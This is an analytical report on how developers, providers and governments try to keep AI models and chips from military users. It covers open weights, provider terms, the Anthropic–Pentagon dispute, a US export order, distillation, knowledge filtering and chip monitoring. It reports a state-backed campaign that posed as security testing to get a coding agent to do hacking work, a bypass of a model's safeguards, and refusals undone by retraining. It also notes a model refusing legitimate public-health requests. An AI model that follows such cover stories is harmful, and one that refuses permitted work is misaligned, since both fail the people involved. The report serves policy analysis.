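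In Commey's calculations, the best policy depends on the assumptions. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing weights with safeguards was best in 44 percent, giving selected defenders early access in 31 percent, keeping the model under the developer's control in 18 percent, and releasing it with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. When Commey narrowed or widened the range of assumptions, the share for keeping control ranged from 8 to 32 percent. The calculations also treat a substitute as either adequate or not. A PLA unit may have an adequate translator but no adequate tool for breaking into a well-defended network, so the best policy could differ by task.

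Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, makes a broader case against restriction. Most countries can't train leading models, and open weights are one of the few ways they can run and adapt AI without depending on a foreign cloud company. Gomes argues that if governments restrict those models without offering a supervised alternative, users will move to smuggled chips, offshore providers and informal copies that are harder to monitor. One country acting alone is unlikely to contain models that people can copy across borders.

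The argument is stronger for a hospital in Brazil than for the PLA. A hospital might accept a supervised service if somebody offered one. The PLA already insists on isolated networks, so foreign monitors would lose little visibility into its use. Much of Gomes's evidence for displacement comes from chip controls, and people may respond differently to restrictions on models.

Gomes would rather build safeguards into the hardware, using chips that can verify what kind of work they are running and block large jobs that nobody has approved. This would address use directly, which a licence can't. But replacing existing chips would take years, and China would have to accept the same features in its own, or a contractor that runs DeepSeek on Huawei's chips would be unaffected.

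For now, hardware limits military use of open models mainly because the largest models need so much of it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights need 1.4 terabytes, more than the GPU memory of a server with eight H200s. R1, a smaller model, fits on that server at one byte per parameter. A PLA unit can therefore download Kimi K3 but may have to wait for the computers to run it, or settle for a smaller model. Chip controls can lengthen that wait even after the weights are public.

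Withholding American models also affects which models civilians use. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, found that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of China's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, making Qwen the largest family there. If American companies publish fewer models, more of the world's software will probably run on Chinese ones. Beijing could withhold weights too, and has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to the House committee. Foreign companies that had built on those models would lose access to new versions, while the PLA could presumably still get them.

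## Limits on hosted models: provider policies and a US export order

A company that keeps a model on its own servers can cut off a customer, which Meta could not do with Llama. But it first has to recognise the customers it wants to exclude. How much it knows about them ranges from a great deal to almost nothing, depending on how they access the model.

### What a provider can see

A customer who opens an account gives the provider a name, a payment method and, through the internet connection, a rough location. The provider also receives every request and can keep copies. It can also compare accounts. If forty share a payment card and send similar requests all night, one customer probably runs them all.

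A hacking campaign from 2025 shows both the value and the limits of this information. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how the attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. They presented the campaign as defensive security testing and had the agent do an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Anthropic detected the campaign in September and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. If the group had used a downloaded model, the developer would have had no activity to detect. But the cover story had worked well enough for the group to break into a few of its targets.

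Hacking is also one of the easier military uses to notice, because an attack on thirty networks produces unusual requests. A staff officer using a model to translate equipment manuals would be much harder to spot.

Many people reach a model through another company's product, and the provider may know only that company, not the customers to whom it resells access. On classified networks the provider can see even less. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), accepted unrebutted evidence that once Anthropic hands its model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it can't read the requests, change the model or shut it down. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, records a risk score for each request, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the scoring can't block anything. Lin called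 the company's rules for military users "purely contractual".

| How the customer gets the model | What the provider can see | What it can do about a forbidden use |
|---|---|---|
| An account with the provider | Account details, payment, location and requests | Refuse requests or close the account |
| Another company's product | That company's account and perhaps the requests, but often not who sent them | Cut off the company and all its customers |
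| Claude on the Pentagon's classified systems | No requests or answers | Object, or stop supplying new versions |

Once the model that Anthropic supplies to the Pentagon is on a classified system, Anthropic has little more control over it than Meta has over a copy of Llama. The Pentagon's model is therefore not really a hosted model, even though nobody can download it from the internet.

Providers that can block requests sometimes block legitimate ones. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The court's account doesn't describe the requests, but scientists preparing for an outbreak may well ask some of the same questions as people planning to cause one.

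### How the terms for military customers changed

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" work until January 2024, when the company deleted that phrase but kept a ban on developing weapons. In mid-2024, Anthropic made an exception to its policy so that selected government agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its bans on weapons design and malicious cyber operations. In February 2025, Google withdrew its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons.

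By 2026 all three companies had agreed to much broader military use.

| Company | What the Pentagon may do | Limits on use | How the company can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the Pentagon excluded it | Most work, including foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations | No mass surveillance of Americans and no lethal autonomous warfare | It can't on classified systems |
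| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to the company | It runs its own monitoring software |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | No veto over lawful uses, according to press reports | Unclear from press reports |

OpenAI announced its agreement in late February 2026, just as Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon collapsed. OpenAI (2026) said that its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, including Anthropic's, partly because it would supply its models only through the cloud, and not on devices that could become part of a weapon. It said it would also run classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses, to verify that nobody crossed its limits. If this works as described, OpenAI can see more of its classified customers' activity than Anthropic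 could.

The Intercept (2026) objected that outsiders had no proof of any of this, and Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage* called the claim about domestic surveillance misleading at best. A ban is hard to combine with permission for everything lawful. Suppose an intelligence agency buys phone location records from data brokers and asks a model to reconstruct the movements of a million Americans. If the law allows that, a clause permitting "all lawful purposes" appears to allow it too, and any protection has to come from other clauses. OpenAI said in March 2026 that it had added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, but it has quoted only parts of the contract, so outsiders can't tell how the clauses fit together.

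Google's agreement, signed in April, seems to leave the company with less control than OpenAI has. According to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026), OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, while Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks. Android Authority's *Google is back in the defense business* (2026) reports that Google also has no veto over how the Pentagon uses the model.

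Close to 600 Google employees signed a letter against the deal, according to Fortune (2026), but management went ahead. In 2018, a similar revolt ended Google's work on Project Maven. Google still refuses some military work. Tom's Hardware reports that in February, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms. But its withdrawal does little to stop the Pentagon from using Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, to help someone else build them.

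None of the three companies was still trying to keep its models from the American military as a whole, though Anthropic and OpenAI ruled out a few tasks. Providers rely much more on where customers are and who owns them to keep their models from foreign militaries.

### Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could use it through a subsidiary elsewhere. That month, Anthropic barred companies more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in countries it doesn't serve. It argued that such companies might have to share data or cooperate with Chinese intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help China's military or to train competing models.

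This is a test of ownership, not of use. A toy maker in Singapore with a Chinese parent company loses access even if it only wants help with bookkeeping. A French laboratory that takes a contract from the Chinese navy passes the ownership test, though it may break other terms. The November 2026 US rule on rented computing power uses a similar test.

But an ownership rule works only on customers who disclose their identity. A barred subsidiary can open an account in an employee's name or buy access from a reseller, and the provider then has to recognise the subsidiary from its behaviour.

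### Anthropic's refusal and the Pentagon's response

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested whether a provider could keep limits that its most powerful customer disliked. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, while they discussed a new military platform, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

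On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

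Anthropic set its two limits partly for technical reasons. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons by itself. It also argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would not be enough. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier and offered to help it switch.

The Pentagon objected to a private company having any veto over lawful operations. In a memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, argued that a supplier of essential software creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful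 military uses (Thayer 2026, *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*).

Evidence in the case weakened the claim that Anthropic might interfere remotely. The company had no access to deployed models, and the government backed away from its claim that it did, according to U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California records. The concern about future versions is harder to dismiss, because the Pentagon will want new models every few months and Anthropic decides how to train them. At a hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it made little difference whether the risk lay in the current model or in one everyone knew the Pentagon would soon need, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). But the Pentagon and its cloud contractors test each new version before approving it, and Lin found nothing in the record to explain why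 testing would miss a hidden problem.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. The company challenged each designation in a different court, winning one case and losing the other.

| | Northern District of California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
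| Whose conduct creates the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | "Sabotage" or "otherwise subvert" a system | Also "manipulate" a product to deny its function |
| Did officials retaliate against Anthropic's speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | The judge struck down the designation | The court upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The different wording of the two laws explains much of the split. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. Katsas wrote that the definition in the broader law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". A company that trains its model to refuse a task could therefore count as manipulating the model, even with good intentions.

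The judges disagreed about retaliation for reasons other than the wording. Lin thought officials wanted to make an example of a critic, and found their behaviour hard to reconcile with real fear of sabotage. They had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security days before declaring it a threat. The day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was protected speech, but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term.

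Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law covered deceptive and subversive acts, not a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. She seems right about the incentives. Anthropic says the March designation has cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), and a smaller company might not survive a similar loss.

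The designation under the 2018 law remains in force and keeps Claude out of Pentagon systems, including those supplied by contractors. The August ruling struck down the other designation, and Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree.

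In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days, or by early September. On 11 September the department was still preparing to move the last classified work off Claude by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). A provider that withdraws, or that the government excludes, can therefore disrupt a military customer for several months, but it can't do much more if competitors offer similar models on easier terms.

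### Uses that providers learned of late

Palantir's Maven system, which helps the American military select targets, reportedly ran Claude during the war with Iran in 2026. In June of that year, The Next Web reported that Amodei didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in one strike. He also said that a human makes the final decision. If so, the strike didn't break Anthropic's rule against autonomous weapons, but the company couldn't have checked whether the person approving a target had weighed the evidence or merely clicked a button.

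A provider in this position can still ask its customers what they are doing. Anthropic seems to have tried this after American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to media reports in the court record, the company raised concerns with Palantir about the use of its technology in the operation. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection. Michael still cited the episode as a reason to doubt whether Claude would keep working in a crisis, so other providers may conclude that even asking is risky.

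In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing a huge number of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company's own review, published that May, had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used Microsoft technology to target or harm people in Gaza.

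Microsoft investigated again, and in September it disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. It said it had not read the customer's data. It relied instead on its own business records, which supported parts of the reporting, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft already had some of this information because it bills customers for storage. But a large storage bill doesn't show whether a customer is keeping phone calls or satellite photographs, so the evidence of what the unit was storing came from reporters with inside sources.

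The Microsoft case shows that a provider can enforce its terms against a foreign military, at least after someone else has found the violation. It is weaker evidence that enforcement stops the activity. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead.

### The export order of June 2026

Governments can also use a provider's control over access, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5, which it had kept from general release because of its hacking abilities. Anthropic added safeguards to Fable to block dangerous cybersecurity work. On 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

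The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models. The letter also threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report based on a copy of the letter.

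Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality on short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Location is a poor guide to nationality, because a Canadian engineer in Texas can share an internet connection with an American colleague. The company would have needed to check the citizenship of every user, and Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) puts the number of people with access to the public model in the hundreds of millions. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers to consider whether they now needed systems to check nationality.

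Two weeks later the department allowed part of the service to resume. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* describes a letter of 26 June that lifted the requirement on Mythos for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable remained unavailable. Although Mythos was the more dangerous model, officials can vet a short list of organisations that defend critical infrastructure, but not the general public.

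On 30 June the department withdrew the order completely. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. In eighteen days, the government went from excluding people by nationality, to admitting organisations by name, to relying on the provider to watch for misuse.

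### The order's legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for the order. One was a power in the Export Control Reform Act to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, which the department had reportedly never used before. The other was the power to inform a company that it needs a licence because of the risk of diversion to military intelligence. Early accounts differ about the legal basis because the government didn't publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggested that the department had used its power to require licences for activities that might involve weapons of mass destruction, but later reports that draw on the letter show that this was wrong.

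Both grounds are open to challenge. The department had long treated remote use of software much like rented computing power, which it did not consider an export. Mayer Brown cites three official opinions to that effect and points out that Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access. The bill would seem unnecessary if the department already had that power. The November rule on rented computing avoids some of this difficulty because it regulates the supply of chips to data centres, whereas the June letter treated a customer's use of the model as the export.

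The order also covered far more people than its stated reason did. The military intelligence rule concerns particular users in particular countries, whereas the order applied equally to civilians in countries such as Canada. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority.

### Reasons for the order and objections to it

The government learned that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The administration says Amazon raised the concern and Anthropic failed to respond seriously. Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the decision was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he attributed the technical assessment to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

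The general worry was reasonable, because a Chinese state-sponsored group had already used Claude for espionage in 2025 and American hosted models were still better at hacking than anything such a group could download. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a British and American government test in July 2026 on a simulated company network, where an attack took 32 steps. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the leading American models 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and the strongest closed models six or seven times. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows what a foreign agency could gain by getting past them.

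The public evidence about this bypass is much less alarming. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also argued that no provider can make its safeguards perfect, so the same standard would stop nearly every new release. Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying this, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the order. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable before its release and approved it.

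A bipartisan group in Congress asked the department to explain its evidence. Its questions included whether other models had the same abilities, whether the department had tested them by the same standard, and whether it had followed the legally required process for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later said that letters of this kind don't need the interagency review that licences do. That answers the question about process for one of the order's two legal grounds, but not obviously for the other.

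The order also harmed people who had nothing to do with foreign intelligence. Businesses and government users in allied countries, some of whom had been using the models for cyber defence, lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski say these users had no remedy under their contracts. European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and a reason to build their own systems. If Europeans do so, or turn to open-weight models, a future American order will have less effect.

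Other developers noticed the order. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, although it disliked the process. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't share their models with the government before release. Over the same period the bureau made little use of its usual tool, the Entity List. As of July, it had added nobody to the list since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008. A private letter is faster than a public listing, but other companies can't read it to learn what to avoid.

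The order immediately failed to divide civilian from military use because it denied the models to everyone. But it showed that a government can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours. No regulator could do that with an open-weight model or with chips that buyers already have.

### Distillation

The power to switch a model off has no effect on the answers it has already given, which another developer can use for distillation. A language model writes one word fragment at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next fragment. If *x* is the request and *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on are the fragments of the hosted model's answer, training adjusts the new model to make this sum smaller:

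−Σ log *p*(*yᵢ* | *x*, *y*₁, …, *yᵢ*₋₁)

If the new model gives the next fragment of the hosted model's answer a probability of 0.1, that fragment adds 2.3 to the sum. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, the fragment adds only 0.1. After training on millions of answers, the new model writes code and works through problems more like the hosted one. The developer needs only the text of the answers, not the hosted model's weights.

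In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of doing this on a large scale, through more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said that it had traced the campaigns partly through internet addresses and other account data, and that one reselling network had run more than 20,000 accounts at once. The network could replace accounts that Anthropic closed.

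These numbers work out to about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach in a few weeks. The provider therefore has to find the pattern across thousands of accounts and work out who is behind them, and outsiders can't easily check its conclusions. Anthropic competes with these companies and favours tighter controls on China, so it has reasons to emphasise the threat. The figure for DeepSeek is small enough that some of the traffic could have been ordinary testing.

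Sixteen million answers are also a small amount of text for AI training. If each contained 1,000 word fragments, they would total 16 billion, or about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek says it used to train V3. Distillation on this scale can improve an existing model, particularly at tasks such as programming, where good examples are expensive to produce, but it can't replace the chips and data needed to build a strong model. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of their recent progress came from Claude's answers.

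The PLA can benefit from a hosted American model without opening an account. A Chinese developer can distil the model and publish the result, which a PLA unit can then download. PLA intelligence researchers used an American model more directly by training a local model partly on its outputs, and they no longer needed the provider once they had those outputs.

Providers can make distillation harder by checking identities, limiting how much each account can use, and hiding a model's reasoning steps. They can also keep records longer. Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for Fable, partly to investigate attempts to get around its safeguards, and said that this created real difficulties with customers. A hospital or law firm may not want an AI company to store its requests for a month. All these measures also apply to honest users, because the fraudulent accounts are hidden among them.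 Closing those accounts later does not affect the model their owners have already trained.

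## Technical attempts to separate military from civilian capability

A provider's terms can forbid a use, but someone has to notice when a customer breaks them. Some engineers would rather build the restriction into the technology. A developer could train a model that never learns certain things, and a chip could report its location or the kind of workload it is running. Lawmakers could also keep some kinds of data out of commercial models.

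### Leaving knowledge out of a model

Developers usually train a model on as much text as they can get and then train it further to refuse dangerous requests. The model still has the knowledge needed to answer those requests, so anyone with the weights can undo the refusals with a little more training, often within a few hundred steps.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion word fragments. They trained some models on the whole collection. For the others, they removed most of the biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon before training began, to keep the models from learning it.

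Their filter could work in two stages. A program searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and set aside any document that contained at least two of them. A small classifier then judged whether these documents were about the unwanted subject, using less than one percent as much computing power as the training. The strictest version skipped the classifier and discarded everything the word search had caught, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase.

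The researchers tested the models on relevant but fairly harmless facts. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of the test, in which they couldn't compare the possible answers. Their scores in unrelated subjects showed no clear decline. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject, using about 300 million word fragments of specialist text. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models given safeguards after training. One of those later safeguards quickly stopped working even when the researchers trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia text, so a customer could remove it by accident.

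A filtered model can still use information included in a request. The filtered models in the study answered well when given a passage containing the answer, and none of the defences tested withstood retraining and supplied text together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right passage may not gain much from the model anyway.

The researchers also doubt that computing power would stop a determined group, since their retraining took only about 17 hours on two H200 chips. They expect good specialist text to be scarcer than computing power. An earlier team spent more than $200,000 making the datasets and tests that this study drew on. That cost might stop an amateur, but it is less than a third of the average value of the AI contracts that China's state-owned companies won from the PLA. A state weapons laboratory also employs people who could write the missing text. Filtering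 an open model is therefore a better defence against small groups than against armed forces.

### Knowledge in removable parts

Filtering a subject out of the training data removes it for everyone, including vaccine researchers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the provider of a hosted model could keep information on the subject in a separate database and give only trusted users access to it. This relies on the model's ability to use information it did not learn in training.

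Another approach, gradient routing, lets a model learn the subject but confines that knowledge to weights that the developer can delete. Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed it in 2024. Training normally adjusts weights throughout a model. A developer using gradient routing might instead reserve 200 million of a model's seven billion weights for virology, so that virology papers adjust only those weights and other text adjusts the rest. The developer can then delete the reserved weights from the public version and keep them in a version for vetted laboratories. The method can also tolerate some labelling mistakes, because an unlabelled virology paper will tend to adjust the weights that already handle virology.

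Igor Shilov and colleagues tested a later version of the method in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) by removing biological knowledge from a small model trained on Wikipedia. Restoring the knowledge took seven times as many training steps as it did when a standard method had removed it after training. The result shows that the idea can work, but not how well it would work in a commercial model, which would be far larger.

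Both approaches separate kinds of knowledge but don't determine which customers are civilian or military. A civilian virologist without the right approval would get the reduced version, while an army medical university might qualify for the complete one. The developer still has to decide whom to trust, as export officials already do.

### Skills that are hard to leave out

Other researchers have had much less success filtering out toxic text. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the documents, whereas a general tendency, such as rudeness, requires no precise knowledge.

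They didn't test military skills, but by similar reasoning, planning, translation and programming would probably be very hard to remove. A model can learn something about planning from recipes, timetables, software manuals and novels. The strictest filter discarded one document in twelve to remove a narrow part of biology. A filter for planning would leave little to train on, and civilian customers want a model that can plan.

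A developer could instead remove only the military examples, such as manuals on ammunition supply. But an army has its own manuals and can train the model on them.

EdgeRunner AI, an American company that makes military AI, did something similar in *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025). It took a 20-billion-parameter model that OpenAI had published and trained it further on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The company then tested it on combat arms, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. The model is small enough to run on a good laptop, yet it matched or beat GPT-5, one of the leading hosted models of the time, in most settings. Its scores on general tests hardly fell. However, EdgeRunner wrote the military tests itself, and answering questions about combat medicine is very different from treating a casualty.

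The computing for this kind of retraining can be very cheap. The biology retraining used 34 chip-hours, or about $136 if a chip rents for $4 an hour, and retraining on military text would cost about the same. ChatBIT's makers had about 100,000 records and a model nearly twice the size. If each record contained 500 tokens (word fragments), one pass through them would take roughly ten hours on a single H200 chip.

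*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) calls the gap between civilian and military applications of modern AI "unusually small". It also explains why cheaply adapting a civilian model may not produce a reliable weapon. A targeting model trained on forests may misidentify vehicles in a desert, and its makers may not find out before a battle. Testing the model and collecting realistic data could easily cost more than training it.

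One proposal is closer oversight of any system that depends on machine learning and helps to choose targets or apply force, whether or not its maker calls it autonomous. Military use is much easier to recognise in a finished targeting system than in a general model, but by the time such a system exists, the developer of the general model may have no control over it.

### What a chip reveals about its work

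Cloud providers already keep records of how customers use their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) describes how a provider could ask customers what a large job is for and then use a program to check whether the chips behave as expected. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) treated reliable classification of this kind as an open question, which two experiments in 2026 partly answered.

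In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine measurements that Nvidia chips already report, including temperature, power draw and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Using only these measurements, without access to the model or its data, a classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy.

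Training is recognisable because it involves steps that running a model does not. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter for each word fragment. Training does the same work, then traces the errors backwards, which takes about four more operations per parameter, and then updates the weights.

Even an accurate classifier can raise many false alarms if training is rare. This one wrongly flagged about 3 percent of jobs that were not training. If a provider ran 1,000 jobs and 20 were training, it would get about 30 false alarms and 20 correct alarms. It could set a stricter threshold to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more training.

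The chip's owner might also tamper with the measurements. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) notes that current chips provide little information an outsider can trust. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided the chip's own reports by clamping a probe around the power cables of an H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, running a model and non-AI computing with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Disguising the work can make detection harder, though it tends to slow the training. An inspector would need access to the building to install such a probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

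Neither experiment tried to tell military from civilian work, and there is little reason to think the same measurements could. Suppose the port laboratory trains a seven-billion-parameter model on 100 million word fragments of container schedules, and later on 100 million fragments of naval supply schedules. At six operations per parameter for each fragment, either job takes about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The chips multiply grids of the same size in the same order for both jobs, and only the values in the grids differ.

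A classifier might still help enforce a rule about the kind of computing, for example by detecting that a company exempted for recommender systems is running something else. It could also help limit large training runs for everyone, which might slow spillover. But to a classifier, simulating a warship's hull looks much like simulating a tanker's. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also warns that training and running a model may become harder to tell apart as the two grow more alike.

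An inspector generally has to look at a computing job's data or requests to learn what the job is for. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to give inspectors tamper-resistant evidence of how operators use their computers, but leaves others to decide which work to allow. Companies and governments will be more reluctant to share this evidence the more it reveals about the data and requests.

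For now, the practical options are simpler. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) looks for checks that officials or companies could introduce within about a year. For end use, it suggests comparing a buyer's declaration with public information about the buyer's business. This would probably miss the port laboratory, as would the red-flag checks that exporters already make.

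### Where a chip is

A chip's location is easier to check than its use, and smuggling makes location important to check. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports one estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The true number is very uncertain because researchers have to infer it from discovered smuggling schemes.

In *Tracking AI Chips*, a report for CSET, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen (2026) assess ways to verify where exported chips are. Tavenner's interview with Feldgoise lists five:

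- physical inspections
- inspections by mail
- video inspections
- inventory software
- geolocation, by satellite, network connections or signal delay

The researchers wanted a method that was verifiable by an outsider, accurate, secure, and repeatable by inspectors. Only physical inspections and checks based on signal delay met all four criteria.

A signal-delay check times how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within four thousandths of a second, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 400 kilometres of the server and can't be in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away. A slow answer is harder to interpret, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy.

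The researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks in any of them. Feldgoise still regards inspections as a useful supplement, particularly for following up suspicious results, and says that signal-delay checks have serious limitations. For example, Avellar points out that they reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. Somebody with physical access to a chip might also copy the secret key that identifies it. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by small differences in their hardware instead, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

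In November 2026, Congress was considering whether to require location checks on AI chips as part of the annual defence bill. When lawmakers first proposed the Chip Security Act, *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025) argued that it was not yet a viable solution. The chip industry's association later called the Act's requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill said Nvidia representatives had privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report. Nvidia did not confirm this.

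Even if the checks worked perfectly, they would test only location. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that would require a way to verify whether chips have been "illegally diverted to destinations of concern". The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, reassures chip owners that the software would not reveal what models their chips train or what data they process.

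| Check | What it can establish | Result for a port laboratory that also works for the navy |
|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Whether a chip is near its approved address | The laboratory passes |
| Power and temperature readings | Whether a chip is training a model, running one or doing other work | Port and navy projects can look the same |
| Comparing declarations with public records | Whether the stated use fits the buyer's known business | The laboratory passes unless the checker finds the navy contract |
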